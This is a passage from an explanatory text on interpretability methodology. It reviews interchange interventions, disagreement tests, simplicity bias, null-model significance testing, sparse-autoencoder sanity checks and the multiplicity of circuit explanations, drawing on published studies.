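The result also affects the earlier dispute. Wu and colleagues argued that using disconnected dimensions is not in itself a fault, but parasite features don't have to use any. Both directions may be active in normal use, for unrelated purposes. Sutter and colleagues treat the illusions of Makelov and colleagues as a special case. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) similarly distinguishes swaps that move harmlessly into disconnected dimensions from swaps that activate hidden pathways by putting the network into states it would not normally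 reach. A parasite feature can be harder to notice than either, since the swapped state may be one that often occurs on other inputs.

An experimenter can tell two explanations apart only by trying a swap for which they imply different results. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, compare this to two iron filings that look and weigh the same, but only one of which is magnetised, so that it takes a magnet to reveal the difference. Successful swaps support the claim that an intervention changes the output under the conditions tested, but they do not show that the intervention acts on *the* mechanism.

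### Charging for complexity, or combining algorithms

Another option is to allow flexible maps but penalize their complexity. Researchers faced the same choice with probes, and their remedies included control tasks and description length. Arora and colleagues have already applied control tasks to learned swaps. But Sutter and colleagues point out that researchers never agreed on how to weigh a probe's accuracy against its simplicity, and recommend deciding case by case.

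The toy example shows why it is hard to decide how large a penalty to put on the map's complexity. The map used to find "A and B agree" needed only one multiplication. A penalty large enough to rule it out might also rule out a correct account of a network that does store a product.

Another response is to accept that the algorithm may be only partly right. Between layers 4 and 11 of the adding model, none of the partial sums fitted perfectly, and Pîslar and colleagues concluded that the model represents different quantities for different inputs. They therefore combined several algorithms into one that uses a different intermediate variable depending on the input. For some inputs it uses none, so they make no claim about how the network handles those inputs.

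Combining algorithms creates a trade-off between faithfulness, measured by interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), and the strength of the hypothesis, measured by how many inputs it assigns to an algorithm with internal variables. An analyst can choose a level of faithfulness and look for the combination that covers the most inputs. On an arithmetic task and a logic task, combined algorithms explained more inputs than single ones at every level of faithfulness.

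Combining algorithms makes partial failures informative, but it does not prevent false successes. Pîslar and colleagues used only rotations, so their extra freedom lies in choosing an algorithm for each input. If an analyst assigns each input whichever algorithm happens to fit it, the IIA will rise even when the assignment reflects nothing in the network. The analyst therefore has to compute the score on inputs that were not used to choose the algorithms.

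## Tests on inputs where the candidate features disagree

An analyst can also test two candidate features against each other without changing the network. If the features have given the same answer on every input so far, the analyst can find or build inputs on which they differ and see which one the network's output matches.

### What disagreement reveals

In the toy task, A and B disagree on green digits below 5 and on black digits of 5 or more, which together make up 10% of inputs. Four versions of the network do as follows, if we assume that a network guesses when its total is zero:

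| Output | Accuracy on ordinary inputs | Accuracy where A and B disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Sign of h1 (uses A) | 100% | 100% |
| Sign of h2 (uses B) | 90% | 0% |
| Sign of h1 + h2 | 95% | 50% |
| Sign of 2h1 + h2 | 100% | 100% |

A network could score 90% on ordinary inputs for many reasons. A score of 0% on a yes-or-no question, on inputs where the features disagree, has far fewer explanations, because a network that merely found the inputs difficult would get about half of them right. If it guessed on 20 such inputs, it would get all of them wrong about once in a million attempts. The test becomes more useful as disagreement becomes rarer. If ink matched the digit on 99.9% of ordinary inputs, a network that used the digit would score 100% on them and a network that used the ink would score 99.9%. On inputs where the ink and the digit disagree, the same networks would score 100% and 0%.

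As the last row shows, the test identifies which feature decides the answer when the two conflict, but it does not show that the network ignores the other.

### Shortcuts in language and vision

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, built a disagreement test for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. They suspected that models used the shortcut of answering that the second sentence follows whenever all its words appear in the first. This shortcut gives the right answer when the first sentence is "The judge was paid by the actor" and the second is "The actor paid the judge", but the wrong answer when the first is "The actor was paid by the judge".

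The standard training set, MNLI, did little to discourage the shortcut, since 2,158 of its pairs fitted it and only 261 contradicted it. In 133 of those 261, the first sentence contained a negation and the second did not, so a model could handle them with another shortcut based on the word "not".

McCoy and colleagues wrote templates that generated 30,000 new pairs. The shortcut, or one of two narrower versions of it, gives the answer "follows" for all of them, and this is right for exactly half. BERT, a leading language model at the time, scored 84% on MNLI's own test set. On the new pairs it scored:

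| Shortcut: the second sentence follows if it is… | Where the shortcut is right | Where it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| made of words from the first | 95% | 16% |
| an unbroken run of words from the first | 99% | 4% |
| a complete clause or phrase of the first | 98% | 16% |

Guessing would have given 50%. People recruited online scored 75% where the shortcuts were right and 77% where they were wrong, so they did not find the second group harder. BERT probably had the information it needed, since another researcher had found that it could match verbs to their subjects, which requires telling subjects from objects. Yet BERT scored 0% when the only difference between the two sentences was that the subject and object were swapped.

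McCoy and colleagues then retrained BERT with 30,000 extra examples from the same templates, about 8% of the size of MNLI, and it got nearly all the test pairs right, so the architecture was not the obstacle. But when they left some sentence types out of the extra examples, BERT still failed on several of those types, and scored 0% on passive sentences.

Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, measured how little of a picture a classifier needs. Using CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, they repeatedly blanked out the pixels that mattered least to the classifier's confidence until 5% remained. One classifier scored 95.2% on whole pictures and 94.8% on these remnants. It scored 10%, the chance level, when the remaining 5% was chosen at random. Four people classified 19.2% of the remnants correctly, compared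 with roughly 94% for people on whole pictures.

This shows that those pixels are sufficient for that classifier, but not that it ignores the rest of a whole picture. The selection procedure also had access to the whole picture and kept the pixels that best supported the classifier's output, so the choice of pixels may reveal the class. A second copy of the same network, trained from a different random start, classified only 25.8% of the pictures correctly from the same remaining pixels. But new networks trained on only a random 5% of each picture's pixels were still about 50% accurate, so the dataset must contain a lot of class information that people can't see.

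For a larger classifier trained on ImageNet, the sufficient pixels were often outside the object. They included bamboo in a picture of a giant panda, and the plate and table in a picture of a pizza. The corresponding tests would use pictures of a panda without bamboo and a round plate without pizza.

### Simplicity as compression

If the training data contain few or no inputs on which two features disagree, something other than accuracy has to determine which one the network learns. Researchers often say that networks have a simplicity bias, meaning that they tend towards simple rules, but this predicts nothing without a measure of simplicity. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, measure it by code length, as Voita and Titov did for probes. They propose that a network behaves as if it chose the rule with the shortest total description:

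total bits = bits to describe the rule + *N* × average bits per label, given the rule,

where *N* is the number of training examples.

Suppose that in the toy task it takes 50 bits to describe how to recognise green ink and 1,000 bits to describe how to recognise a digit of 5 or more. The digit determines every label, so the digit rule needs no further bits for the labels. Ink is right on 90% of inputs, so the ink rule needs another 0.47 bits per label. With *N* examples, the ink rule has the shorter total description until 0.47*N* exceeds 950, at about 2,000 examples. If ink were right on 99% of inputs, the ink rule would stay shorter until nearly 12,000 examples. If ink and digit always agreed, it would be shorter for any number of examples.

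Marty and colleagues tested the idea on images of handwritten digits, which a network had to classify as below or above 5. Colour and a small watermark at the edge of the image also correlated with the answer. Colour was easy to learn but unreliable. The watermark predicted the answer very well, but only for a network that memorised a whole bank of patterns. To find out which feature a trained network relied on, the researchers shuffled one feature at a time among the test images and measured the drop in accuracy.

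When colour competed with the digit, networks trained on few examples relied on colour and those trained on more relied on the digit. When the digit competed with the watermark, networks relied on the digit at intermediate training set sizes and switched to the watermark at larger ones. Extra data therefore helped in the first case but made the networks less robust in the second. Across all the variations tested, the predicted and observed switching points correlated at 0.976.

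The fit is impressive, but it is partly due to how the theory measures simplicity. To estimate how many bits a rule takes to describe, Marty and colleagues train networks on data in which only that rule's feature is informative, and measure how quickly the networks learn it. A feature therefore counts as simple if networks learn it quickly on its own, and the theory predicts how networks use two features together from how they learn each one alone. Marty and colleagues also assume that each candidate rule uses separate features. Their real networks shifted gradually and relied on both features near the switching point.

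### Feature strength

Experiments from 2026 measured the same kind of competition among 37 properties of short texts, including language, emotional tone, the presence of code, and lying. In a typical case, researchers fine-tuned a small language model, Qwen3-1.7B, to tell Spanish code from English prose, without indicating which difference mattered. When they tested it on Spanish prose and English code, it sorted the texts by language.

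The researchers ran this test on 663 pairs of properties. A single number for each property, its strength *s*, was enough to predict most of the results:

how strongly the classifier follows A over B ≈ *s*(A) − *s*(B).

The strengths work like chess ratings. Strengths estimated from all the other pairs predicted the winner of a left-out pair 92.4% of the time. For linear probes on the original model's activations, the figure was 96.5%.

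The result for probes has a simple mathematical explanation. Let **a** be the change in the average activations when A goes from false to true, and **b** the same for B. If A and B always agree in the training data, the two classes differ by **a** + **b**, and a simple linear probe points in roughly that direction. For an input where A is true and B is false, the probe's score, measured from the midpoint between the classes, is

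(**a** + **b**) · (**a** − **b**) / 2 = (|**a**|² − |**b**|²) / 2.

The probe therefore follows whichever property moves the activations more. In the toy network with h1 shrunk to ±0.1, |**a**|² is 0.04 for the digit and |**b**|² is 4 for the ink. A probe trained on data where digit and ink always matched would therefore follow the ink, even though the network's output follows the digit.

The whole model, when trained further, did not follow this rule closely, and its strengths agreed only moderately with those of the probes. Different learners can therefore learn different features from the same data. Naming the intended property in the prompt usually moved the retrained model towards it, but hardly affected the probes.

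Language and "leetspeak", in which digits replace some of the letters, were among the strongest properties. Lying, sycophancy and harmful advice were among the weakest. A lie detector will therefore probably learn the wrong difference if the lies in its training examples also differ from the honest statements in some more conspicuous way.

The researchers also added counterexamples, which are texts where the two properties disagree and the label follows the weaker one. Their effect depended on their number, not their share of the data. The compression account suggests why. A rule that gets 100 labels wrong out of 1,000 needs about 470 bits to correct them, and one that gets 100 wrong out of 10,000 needs about 810, so the pressure to drop the rule increases even though the share of counterexamples is ten times smaller.

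These findings are preliminary. AI tools did most of the coding, and the person who wrote up the work thought it more likely than not that at least one conclusion was wrong, but gave the overall story about an 80% chance of being right. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (2025), which studies other training methods for language models, also found no simple rule, reporting that models often, but not always, do worse with strong spurious correlations than with weak ones.

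### Counting brackets or nesting them

A disagreement test normally requires running the network on the new inputs. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) tried to predict the result from the network's internals on familiar inputs alone.

Researchers trained 270 small transformers to accept or reject strings of brackets. Two rules fitted all the training data. The counting rule accepts a string if it has as many opening as closing brackets. The nesting rule also requires every closing bracket to close an earlier opening one.

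| String | Counting rule | Nesting rule | Where it could occur |
|---|---|---|---|
| (()()) | accept | accept | training |
|)) | reject | reject | training |
| ))(( | accept | reject | test on new strings only |

The transformers had one, two or three layers and differed in width, random starting weights, the order of the training examples and weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small. All reached at least 99% accuracy on familiar strings. Li and colleagues then gave them 1,000 strings of the third type and scored their answers by the nesting rule, so a network following the counting rule would get 0%.

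Sixty-six networks scored exactly 0%, and 61 of these had only one layer. Twenty-eight scored at least 90%, all with two or three layers. Another 18, all with one layer and no weight decay, scored about 55%. These 18 gave nearly identical answers, so they were not guessing at random. They accepted a string if its first bracket was an opening one, and about 55% of the new strings began with a closing bracket.

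Nobody had proposed this third rule, and it showed up only in the networks' individual answers. It can't explain the 18 networks' success on familiar strings, because it accepts half of the strings that they should reject. Li and colleagues suspect that it is left over from early training and that the networks learned to suppress it only on familiar inputs. So a disagreement test shows which rule a network follows on those inputs, but we need a further reason to think that the same rule produced its original score.

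### Attention heads that forecast the rule

Li and colleagues looked for signs of nesting by keeping a running total for each string, adding 1 for each opening bracket and subtracting 1 for each closing one. A string with equal numbers of each is properly nested if the total never drops below zero. Each position where the total is below zero is a violation. In ")()(", the totals are −1, 0, −1 and 0, so the first and third positions are violations.

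The researchers measured how much attention each head paid to each bracket from the end of the string, where the network gives its answer. They counted a head as hierarchical if its attention separated violations from all other positions on at least 80% of the strings that contained both. The two main types were violation-detecting heads, which always attend more to violations, and sign-matching heads, which attend more to violations if the total ends below zero and more to the other positions otherwise. On ")()(", a violation-detecting head would favour the first and third brackets, and a sign-matching head would favour the second and fourth.

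Of the two- and three-layer networks that had a hierarchical head on familiar strings, 96% followed the nesting rule on more than half of the new strings. But about a third of the networks that followed the nesting rule had no such head. No one-layer network had a hierarchical head, and none learned the nesting rule.

Li and colleagues also measured how well several predictors could pick out networks that follow the nesting rule, using networks that had played no part in fitting the predictors. The scores are AUROCs, so 0.5 is chance:

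| Predictor | Other networks with familiar settings | Networks with a new combination of depth and weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Presence of a hierarchical head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Five general attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Depth, width and weight decay | 0.95 | 0.54 |

A network's training settings predicted which rule it had learned better than its internal signs did. Depth and weight decay strongly affect which rule a network learns, and they probably also account for part of the link between heads and rules. But for a new combination of settings, knowing the settings did not help predict the rule, while the internal signs still helped somewhat.

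The five statistics in the middle row include how far along the string the attention is centred and the largest weight on any one bracket. None of them involves violations, yet they did slightly better than the hierarchical heads. The forecast therefore does not depend on understanding the heads correctly.

### When removing a head helps

Li and colleagues then made every attention head weight all positions equally. Other researchers had shown that a transformer can check nesting with uniform attention, so this change would not necessarily stop a model from applying the rule.

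The results depended on the type of head. Networks with violation-detecting heads became worse at following the nesting rule on the new strings, which suggests that the heads supported it, while networks with sign-matching heads became better at following it. Both types of head were associated with the nesting rule across the whole collection, but the sign-matching heads seemed to interfere with it. Li and colleagues found the same pattern when they flattened one head at a time or used each head's average attention instead.

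This comparison classified the heads by their behaviour on the new strings, but a real forecast has to classify them by their behaviour on familiar strings. The two classifications differ, since a quarter of the heads that were sign-matching on familiar strings consistently favoured violations on new ones. Under the familiar-string classification, flattening the attention tended to lower accuracy on the new strings for both types. So the heads that made the forecast possible were not, on the whole, the ones that worked against the rule, and the contrast between the two types is weaker evidence for prediction without causation than it first appears.

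Flattening attention lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average, and its effects on familiar and new strings were only weakly correlated, at 0.24. An analyst who tested only familiar strings would have concluded that attention patterns hardly mattered. Li and colleagues suggest that the networks contain backups that can replace a missing part on familiar inputs but fail on unusual ones. If so, a part that looks dispensable on ordinary data may still determine what the network does when two features disagree.

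### Turning statements into questions

The second experiment is a clearer case of prediction without causation. Li and colleagues studied 79 language models that turn English statements into questions. For example, "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" should become "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?" A model can do this by moving either the first auxiliary verb or the main clause's auxiliary, and both rules produce the same question for every training sentence.

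The main-clause rule and the first-auxiliary rule disagree on how to turn "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" into a question. The main-clause rule gives "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?", while the first-auxiliary rule gives the ungrammatical "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" The models shared one design and differed essentially only in their random seeds, so nobody could have predicted from the training settings which rule a given model would follow.

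The internal sign was an attention head, in the first three of the six layers, that paid substantial attention to the main auxiliary just before the model began the question. Fifty-nine of the 79 models had at least one. Li and colleagues report that 76% of these 59 models used the main-clause rule on most of the new sentences, and that 85% of the models that used this rule had such a head. These figures imply that about 40% of the models without the head also used the rule, so the sign is informative but far from decisive.

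Removing all such heads from the 59 models changed their average preference for the main-clause rule by less than one percentage point on the new sentences, and accuracy on familiar sentences stayed perfect. Other parts of the models could be compensating for the missing heads, but the result gives no reason to think that the heads produce the rule.

Kaufmann, Li and colleagues (2024) had used an early version of the bracket study to argue, in *Causation Does Not Imply Correlation*, that intervention is not the only basis for explaining a model, because observation can also predict behaviour on new inputs. Li and colleagues compare this to genetics, where studies have linked red hair with sensitivity to painkillers. Hair colour helps predict a patient's response, though nobody would expect dye to change that response.

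### Predicting mistakes from features the model uses

Other evidence favours causal features. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) asked when one model would answer correctly, whereas Li and colleagues had asked which rule each of many models would follow. They worked mainly with Llama-3-8B-Instruct on five tasks, including finding the indirect object and judging whether a price lies within a given range.

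Huang and colleagues' best method, counterfactual simulation, builds on interchange interventions. For the indirect object, the variable records whether the right name came first or second. They locate it with distributed alignment search on ordinary sentences. They then copy its value from a new sentence into several others that the model already gets right. If the model chooses the name in the position given by the copied value, it probably computed the variable correctly for the new sentence, and its answer to that sentence is probably correct.

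They compared this with the model's own confidence and with probes trained to predict correctness. The table gives AUROCs for the indirect-object task, on ordinary sentences and on sentences with names from another language, which lowered the model's accuracy from 98% to 83%:

| Method | Ordinary sentences | Names from another language |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual simulation | 0.999 | 0.997 |
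| The model's confidence | 0.935 | 0.767 |
| Correctness probe on the causal variable | 0.914 | 0.806 |
| Correctness probe on the last word of the prompt | 0.822 | 0.607 |
| Correctness probe on everything except the variable | 0.737 | 0.541 |
| How clearly the variable takes one of its values | 0.804 | 0.611 |

The probe on the causal variable held up better than the probes on other activations. But the method in the last row also uses the causal variable and failed badly on the new names, so using the right feature was not always enough. Counterfactual simulation gave the best prediction on eight of the ten kinds of shifted input. This task suited simulation because researchers already know its mechanism well. On ordinary multiple-choice exam questions, where they know little about the mechanism, the model's confidence did slightly better than simulation.

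Some features in early layers had strong causal effects, with high interchange intervention accuracy, but poorly predicted which answers would be correct on shifted inputs. Huang and colleagues think the model computes these features easily whether or not it answers correctly. A network may depend on such a feature for every right answer without the feature explaining why it gets one input right and another wrong.

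Vision researchers have started to use internal mechanisms in a similar way. *Inside-Out* (2026) uses circuits in vision transformers to predict how well the models will perform on new, unlabelled data, on the grounds that measures based only on outputs are often unreliable.

### Whether prediction is enough

These studies bear on the dispute between realists and instrumentalists in the philosophy of science. Realists hold that the things a successful theory mentions, such as quarks, exist and act on the world. Instrumentalists hold that a theory's purpose is to predict what we observe. Li and colleagues call their aim instrumentalist. They count a hierarchical structure as part of a good account of a network if it helps predict the network's behaviour, whether or not the network computes with it. A realist would accept a feature as an explanation only if the network uses it.

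The bracket study is awkward for instrumentalists, who judge an explanation only by how well it predicts. By that standard, the best account of most of these networks would be a list of their training settings, which doesn't show how a network classifies a string. An instrumentalist can reply that good predictions should extend to new settings, where the list failed. But general attention statistics predicted as well as the hierarchical heads in those settings. Prediction therefore justifies looking inside the networks, but not the claim that they represent nesting.

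The same study is also a problem for the realist. Flattening attention barely affected accuracy on familiar strings, so by that test the attention patterns hardly explain the networks' success there. On new strings, it had large effects. The realist therefore has to say on which inputs a network must use a feature for that feature to explain its success. Whether the network uses the feature may differ between the inputs that produced the score and the inputs that separate the candidate explanations.

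Realism accounts better for Huang and colleagues' results because it gives a reason to expect them. If an answer depends on a feature, the two should stay correlated as long as the network works in the same way. A feature that merely accompanies right answers may stop doing so when the inputs change. The exceptions in the early layers show only that the network's use of a feature isn't enough for that feature to predict success, since the feature must also vary with success.

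The two studies disagree less than they seem to, because a feature can predict how networks in a collection behave without affecting the behavior of any of them. Suppose some training method produced the ink unit h2 only in toy networks whose output followed the digit. The presence of h2 would then predict a perfect score on the disagreement set, although deleting it would change nothing. It would be reasonable to use such a feature to choose among 79 trained models, but not to change a model's rule. Trying to do so with a sign-matching head in a bracket network might even have the opposite of the intended effect.

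## False positives and rival explanations that fit equally well

Chance correlations can also pass significance tests. At the 5% level, about 5% of irrelevant directions in a network's activations will pass, so an analyst who tests 1,000 of them against the verdicts of film reviews should expect about 50 false positives. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests. Here the threshold becomes 0.00005, which keeps the chance of even one false positive at or below 5%. However, directions with a modest but real correlation may also fail this stricter test.

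### A dead salmon and a random network

Brain scans have the same problem on a larger scale. A typical scan divides the brain into about 130,000 small volumes (voxels), so uncorrected tests at the 5% level would give about 6,500 false hits. In *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009) scanned a dead salmon while showing it photographs of people in social situations and asking it what emotion the people were feeling. The standard analysis, without correction, found voxels that seemed to respond to the task. In Live Science's *Dead Salmon 'Responds' to Pictures of People*, Bennett said the aim was to get the minority of researchers who still reported uncorrected statistics to correct them.

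*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) repeats the demonstration with BERT. The researchers gave the network random weights, so it had learned nothing, and ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it. They averaged each layer's activations over each sentence and found the directions along which these averages varied most. Several of those directions correlated with the review's sentiment at the 5% level. The researchers deliberately did not correct for multiple comparisons, and they expect that doing so would remove these weak correlations.

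A simple probe trained on the same activations also predicted sentiment better than chance. Correcting for multiple tests would not remove this result, because it isn't luck. A random network still turns "wonderful" and "dreadful" into different activations, and a probe can learn which activations go with praise. The random network therefore has a sentiment feature in the broad sense of "feature", but the network has no success for that feature to explain.

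### Interpretable features in untrained networks

People can find meaning even in random directions. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a 2021 experiment in which annotators looked for a common pattern in the sentences that most strongly activated a unit or a random direction in BERT. They found one in 80% of the sets for units and 82% of the sets for random directions, compared with 14% of the sets of randomly chosen sentences. So the sentences that most strongly activate a random direction do often resemble one another, but the resemblance doesn't show that BERT uses the direction.

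Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested whether sparse autoencoders have this problem. They trained autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of the same models with random weights. They scored each autoencoder by having a language model describe a sample of its latents, then judge from each description whether marked words in a text activated the latent. On the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. As a control, they fed the trained model fresh random noise in place of each word, and the scores fell almost to chance.

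Heap and colleagues suggest that the interpretable structure an autoencoder finds in an untrained network may come from the text itself. Most words and topics are rare, so a list *z* of which ones appear in a text is mostly zeros. If a network's input is *Dz* for some matrix *D*, multiplying it by random weights *W* gives (*WD*)*z*, which is a different mixture of the same sparse list. An autoencoder can then recover parts of *z* even though the network has learned nothing. Random layers may also make activations sparser, and they leave open which effect matters more.

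The scores didn't reflect a difference between the trained and random models. In the trained models, latents in later layers responded to a wider range of words, whereas in the random ones they responded to only one word or a few. A high average score is therefore no evidence that an autoencoder has found something in a trained network, though the study doesn't show that autoencoders find nothing there.

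*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) randomised the autoencoder instead of the network, using trained models, mainly Gemma-2-2B. When each direction had to stay close to a random starting point, the descriptions scored 0.88, compared with 0.90 after normal training, and the share of variation that the autoencoder could rebuild fell from 0.85 to 0.79. This constraint was fairly loose, since "close" meant a cosine similarity of at least 0.8, which let each direction turn by about 37°. When the directions were fixed completely at their random starting points, the rebuilt share dropped to 0.58, and scores on a test of editing facts fell from 0.72–0.74 to 0.57–0.62. Probes that used a single latent still did as well as with normal training at one setting (0.70 each), probably because some of the 73,728 latents will match any concept by chance.

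In their other experiment, they built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions and trained four kinds of autoencoder to find them. When some directions were much rarer than others, as in real data, all four reconstructed about 71% of the variation, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true directions and the fourth recovered 43%.

Other tests do separate learned features from accidental ones. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues trained 96 autoencoders on the same layer of GPT-2, changing only the random seed. About 45% of the features in one autoencoder reappeared in nearly all the others, and 8% in almost none. On a GPT-2 with random weights, the descriptions again scored well, but the features did not recur. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) looks for features in a model's individual units and finds few false positives in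 its random control. None of 175 candidates reached the threshold in random versions of two models, and 11 did in a third.

### Testing against a null model

A null model is a network that is known to lack the proposed feature or mechanism. The analyst studies it in exactly the same way as the real network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns this comparison into a statistical test:

1. Choose a score for the explanation, such as a probe's accuracy on new inputs, and compute it for the real network.
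2. Build *B* null models and repeat the whole analysis on each, including any search for the best layer or direction.
3. Count the null models that score at least as well as the real network, and compute

*p* = (1 + that count) / (*B* + 1).

The added 1 stands for the real network. If the real network were no different from the null models, it would be equally likely to take any place in a ranking of all *B* + 1 scores. With 20 null models, it would come first one time in 21, so the smallest possible *p* is 1/21, or 0.048. With 19 it would be exactly 0.05, and with 100 it would be 0.0099. The test is valid for any number of draws, but it cannot produce a small *p* from only a few. An analyst who tests all 12 layers of BERT separately and applies the Bonferroni correction needs a *p* of at most 0.05/12, or about 0.0042, in some layer, which takes at least 239 draws.

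The search in step 2 can also include all the layers or latents at once. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) compares two groups of texts and takes the largest difference in average activation across all of an autoencoder's latents. With the real group labels, that difference was 31.55. Across 200 random shuffles of the labels, it averaged 1.43 and never reached 31.55. This gives *p* = 1/201, or about 0.005, which already accounts for the number of latents searched. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) warns that causal experiments need similar care, since an analyst who scans many circuits and reports the best one will overestimate how good it is.

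The choice of null model decides what the test can show:

| Null model | What it leaves intact | What beating it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| All weights random | The architecture and the inputs | Training produced the effect |
| One block of layers re-initialised | The rest of the trained network | What that block learned contributes to the effect |
| Activations randomly rotated | Everything a linear probe could read from the whole layer | The effect depends on particular units |
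| Labels shuffled | The network and its activations | The effect depends on the real labels, not just on flexible fitting |

The wrong null model makes the test useless. A linear probe on a whole layer can undo a rotation by changing its weights, so it scores the same on every rotated copy and *p* is always 1. Rotation suits claims about single units, such as "h1 holds A". A partly trained network can also serve as a null model for finding out when a feature appeared.

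*What Would Falsify It?* (2026) uses two nulls to test a direction that researchers fit to data and then use to change a model's output. One is a random direction that matches the typical spread of the activations. The other is fitted in the usual way, but to shuffled labels. The second is usually harder to beat because the fitting procedure can exploit accidental patterns in the data, as it could with the real labels.

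### What the test removes and what it leaves

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies the test to three probing results, with 100 random networks for each. Probes for sentiment did much better than guessing at every layer of the trained BERT, but the test could not distinguish them from probes on random versions of BERT at any layer. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers did significantly better than those on the random networks. The other layers may still contain the information, since much of it is in the word vectors at the input and random layers pass it on.

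In the third case, the effect remained after comparison with a randomised control. The researchers probed Pythia-160m for the latitude and longitude of places, and this time the control kept the trained word vectors and randomised everything else. The word vectors alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in location. Random layers lowered this to about 38% by the end of the network, while the trained layers raised it slightly and finished well above the random ones. The model therefore does learn something about geography beyond what its word vectors contain.

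Full randomisation rules out explanations that fit an untrained network just as well but, like other probing results, leaves open whether the trained network uses the feature. If training had produced the toy network's unused ink unit, a probe for ink would outperform the same probe on any number of random networks. *Localizing predictive concepts encoded in neural representations via hierarchical testing* (2026) tests groups of units for information that the rest of the layer lacks. According to the paper, a significant result on activations holds "whether or not the network uses them". A non-significant result doesn't prove that the information is absent either. In the variant with two copies of A, neither h1 nor h3 adds anything to the other, so testing them one at a time would find nothing.

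### Forty-five thousand explanations of one small network

Explanations can also pass every test and still conflict. Méloux and colleagues studied this in networks small enough that they could list all the candidate explanations. One network had two hidden layers of three units each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. In the toy task, "A and B disagree" is an XOR.

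One way to compute the exclusive or (XOR) of two inputs is to check that at least one is true and that they are not both true. Another is to check whether the first is true without the second, or the second without the first. Méloux and colleagues counted 56 such formulas with at most three steps.

They first ran every possible part of the network on its own and found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly. They then listed the ways to read each circuit's units as logic gates that fitted the activations, and found 535.8 per circuit on average, or about 45,500 in all. They also started from the algorithm instead, testing only two of the 56 formulas and looking for places in the network where swapping internal states had the predicted effect. They found 159 places with perfect interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), including at least one for each formula.

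The 45,500 circuits probably include many that are nearly identical, since adding a harmless connection to a perfect circuit often gives another perfect circuit. The result for the two formulas is harder to dismiss because they describe different intermediate steps, and the swaps could not show which steps the network takes.

As the networks' hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect alignments rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of interpretations, but only up to about four gates. In a network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

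Nobody can list all the candidate explanations for a large language model's behavior, so the experiments don't prove that it has as many as the smaller networks tested. Méloux and colleagues answer that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models needs to explain why.

### Two explanations that mirror each other

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a small example in which choosing the simplest candidate fails. A network receives an input *X* that is 0 or 1. Two internal units, L and R, each copy *X*, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. A circuit keeps some of the units and sets the others to 0.

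The circuit with only L always gives the right output, and so does the circuit with only R. The circuit with both is also right but larger, so a preference for simplicity excludes it and leaves the other two tied. Swapping the names L and R leaves the network unchanged but turns one explanation into the other, so any preference for short, elegant or plausible explanations that treats the two units alike must rate them equally.

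Now suppose we force one unit to 1 while *X* is 0:

| | Ordinary inputs | Force L to 1 when *X* is 0 | Force R to 1 when *X* is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The network | outputs *X* | 1 | 1 |
| Circuit with L only | outputs *X* | 1 | 0 |
| Circuit with R only | outputs *X* | 0 | 1 |
| Circuit with both | outputs *X* | 1 | 1 |

The circuit with only L has no R, so it wrongly predicts that forcing R changes nothing. The only circuit that matches the network in every column is the one that had been rejected as less simple. Forcing L to 1 is an interchange intervention because L has that value whenever *X* is 1.

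### Narrower explanations or richer questions

A task is identifiable if the evidence singles out one explanation. It can fail to do so for two reasons, with different cures.

Underspecification means that many explanations fit the same observations. It mostly affects methods that read activations, such as probes and sparse autoencoders. In the toy network, a linear probe gets every input right if its weight on h1 is positive and larger than the absolute value of its weight on h2, so infinitely many probes are perfect. We can fix this by allowing fewer explanations. If probes can use only one unit, the only perfect one reads h1.

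Overdetermination means that the network has several pathways, each sufficient for the behaviour, as with L and R or the backup heads that take over when other heads are removed. Restricting the candidate explanations doesn't help here, because more than one is correct and the restriction may exclude a correct one. The remedy is more detailed testing, usually by intervening on individual parts of the network.

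Restricting the class of explanations and asking richer questions both have limits. Too narrow a class misses anything the network encodes differently, as linear probes miss whether A and B agree. Richer questions work only if the analyst knows which ones to ask, and in a large network a backup mechanism may operate on only some inputs. They also fail if the class is too wide, since flexible alignment maps can reach perfect interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) even on random networks. An analyst therefore often needs to combine the two approaches.

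The features that Gerasimov and colleagues could not reproduce seem to be a case of underspecification. Individually they almost never recurred, but together they covered much the same region of the activations in every run. Each autoencoder had apparently learned different axes for that region. Removing these features did little harm to GPT-2's predictions, even when the researchers removed four times as many of them as stable features.

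### Stating the task in advance

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes that researchers treat an explanation as a simpler model that must answer questions about the network. They would specify three things: a set of questions *q*, with a weight for each; a set of admissible explanations *e*; and a measure *D* of how wrong an answer is. The error of an explanation is then

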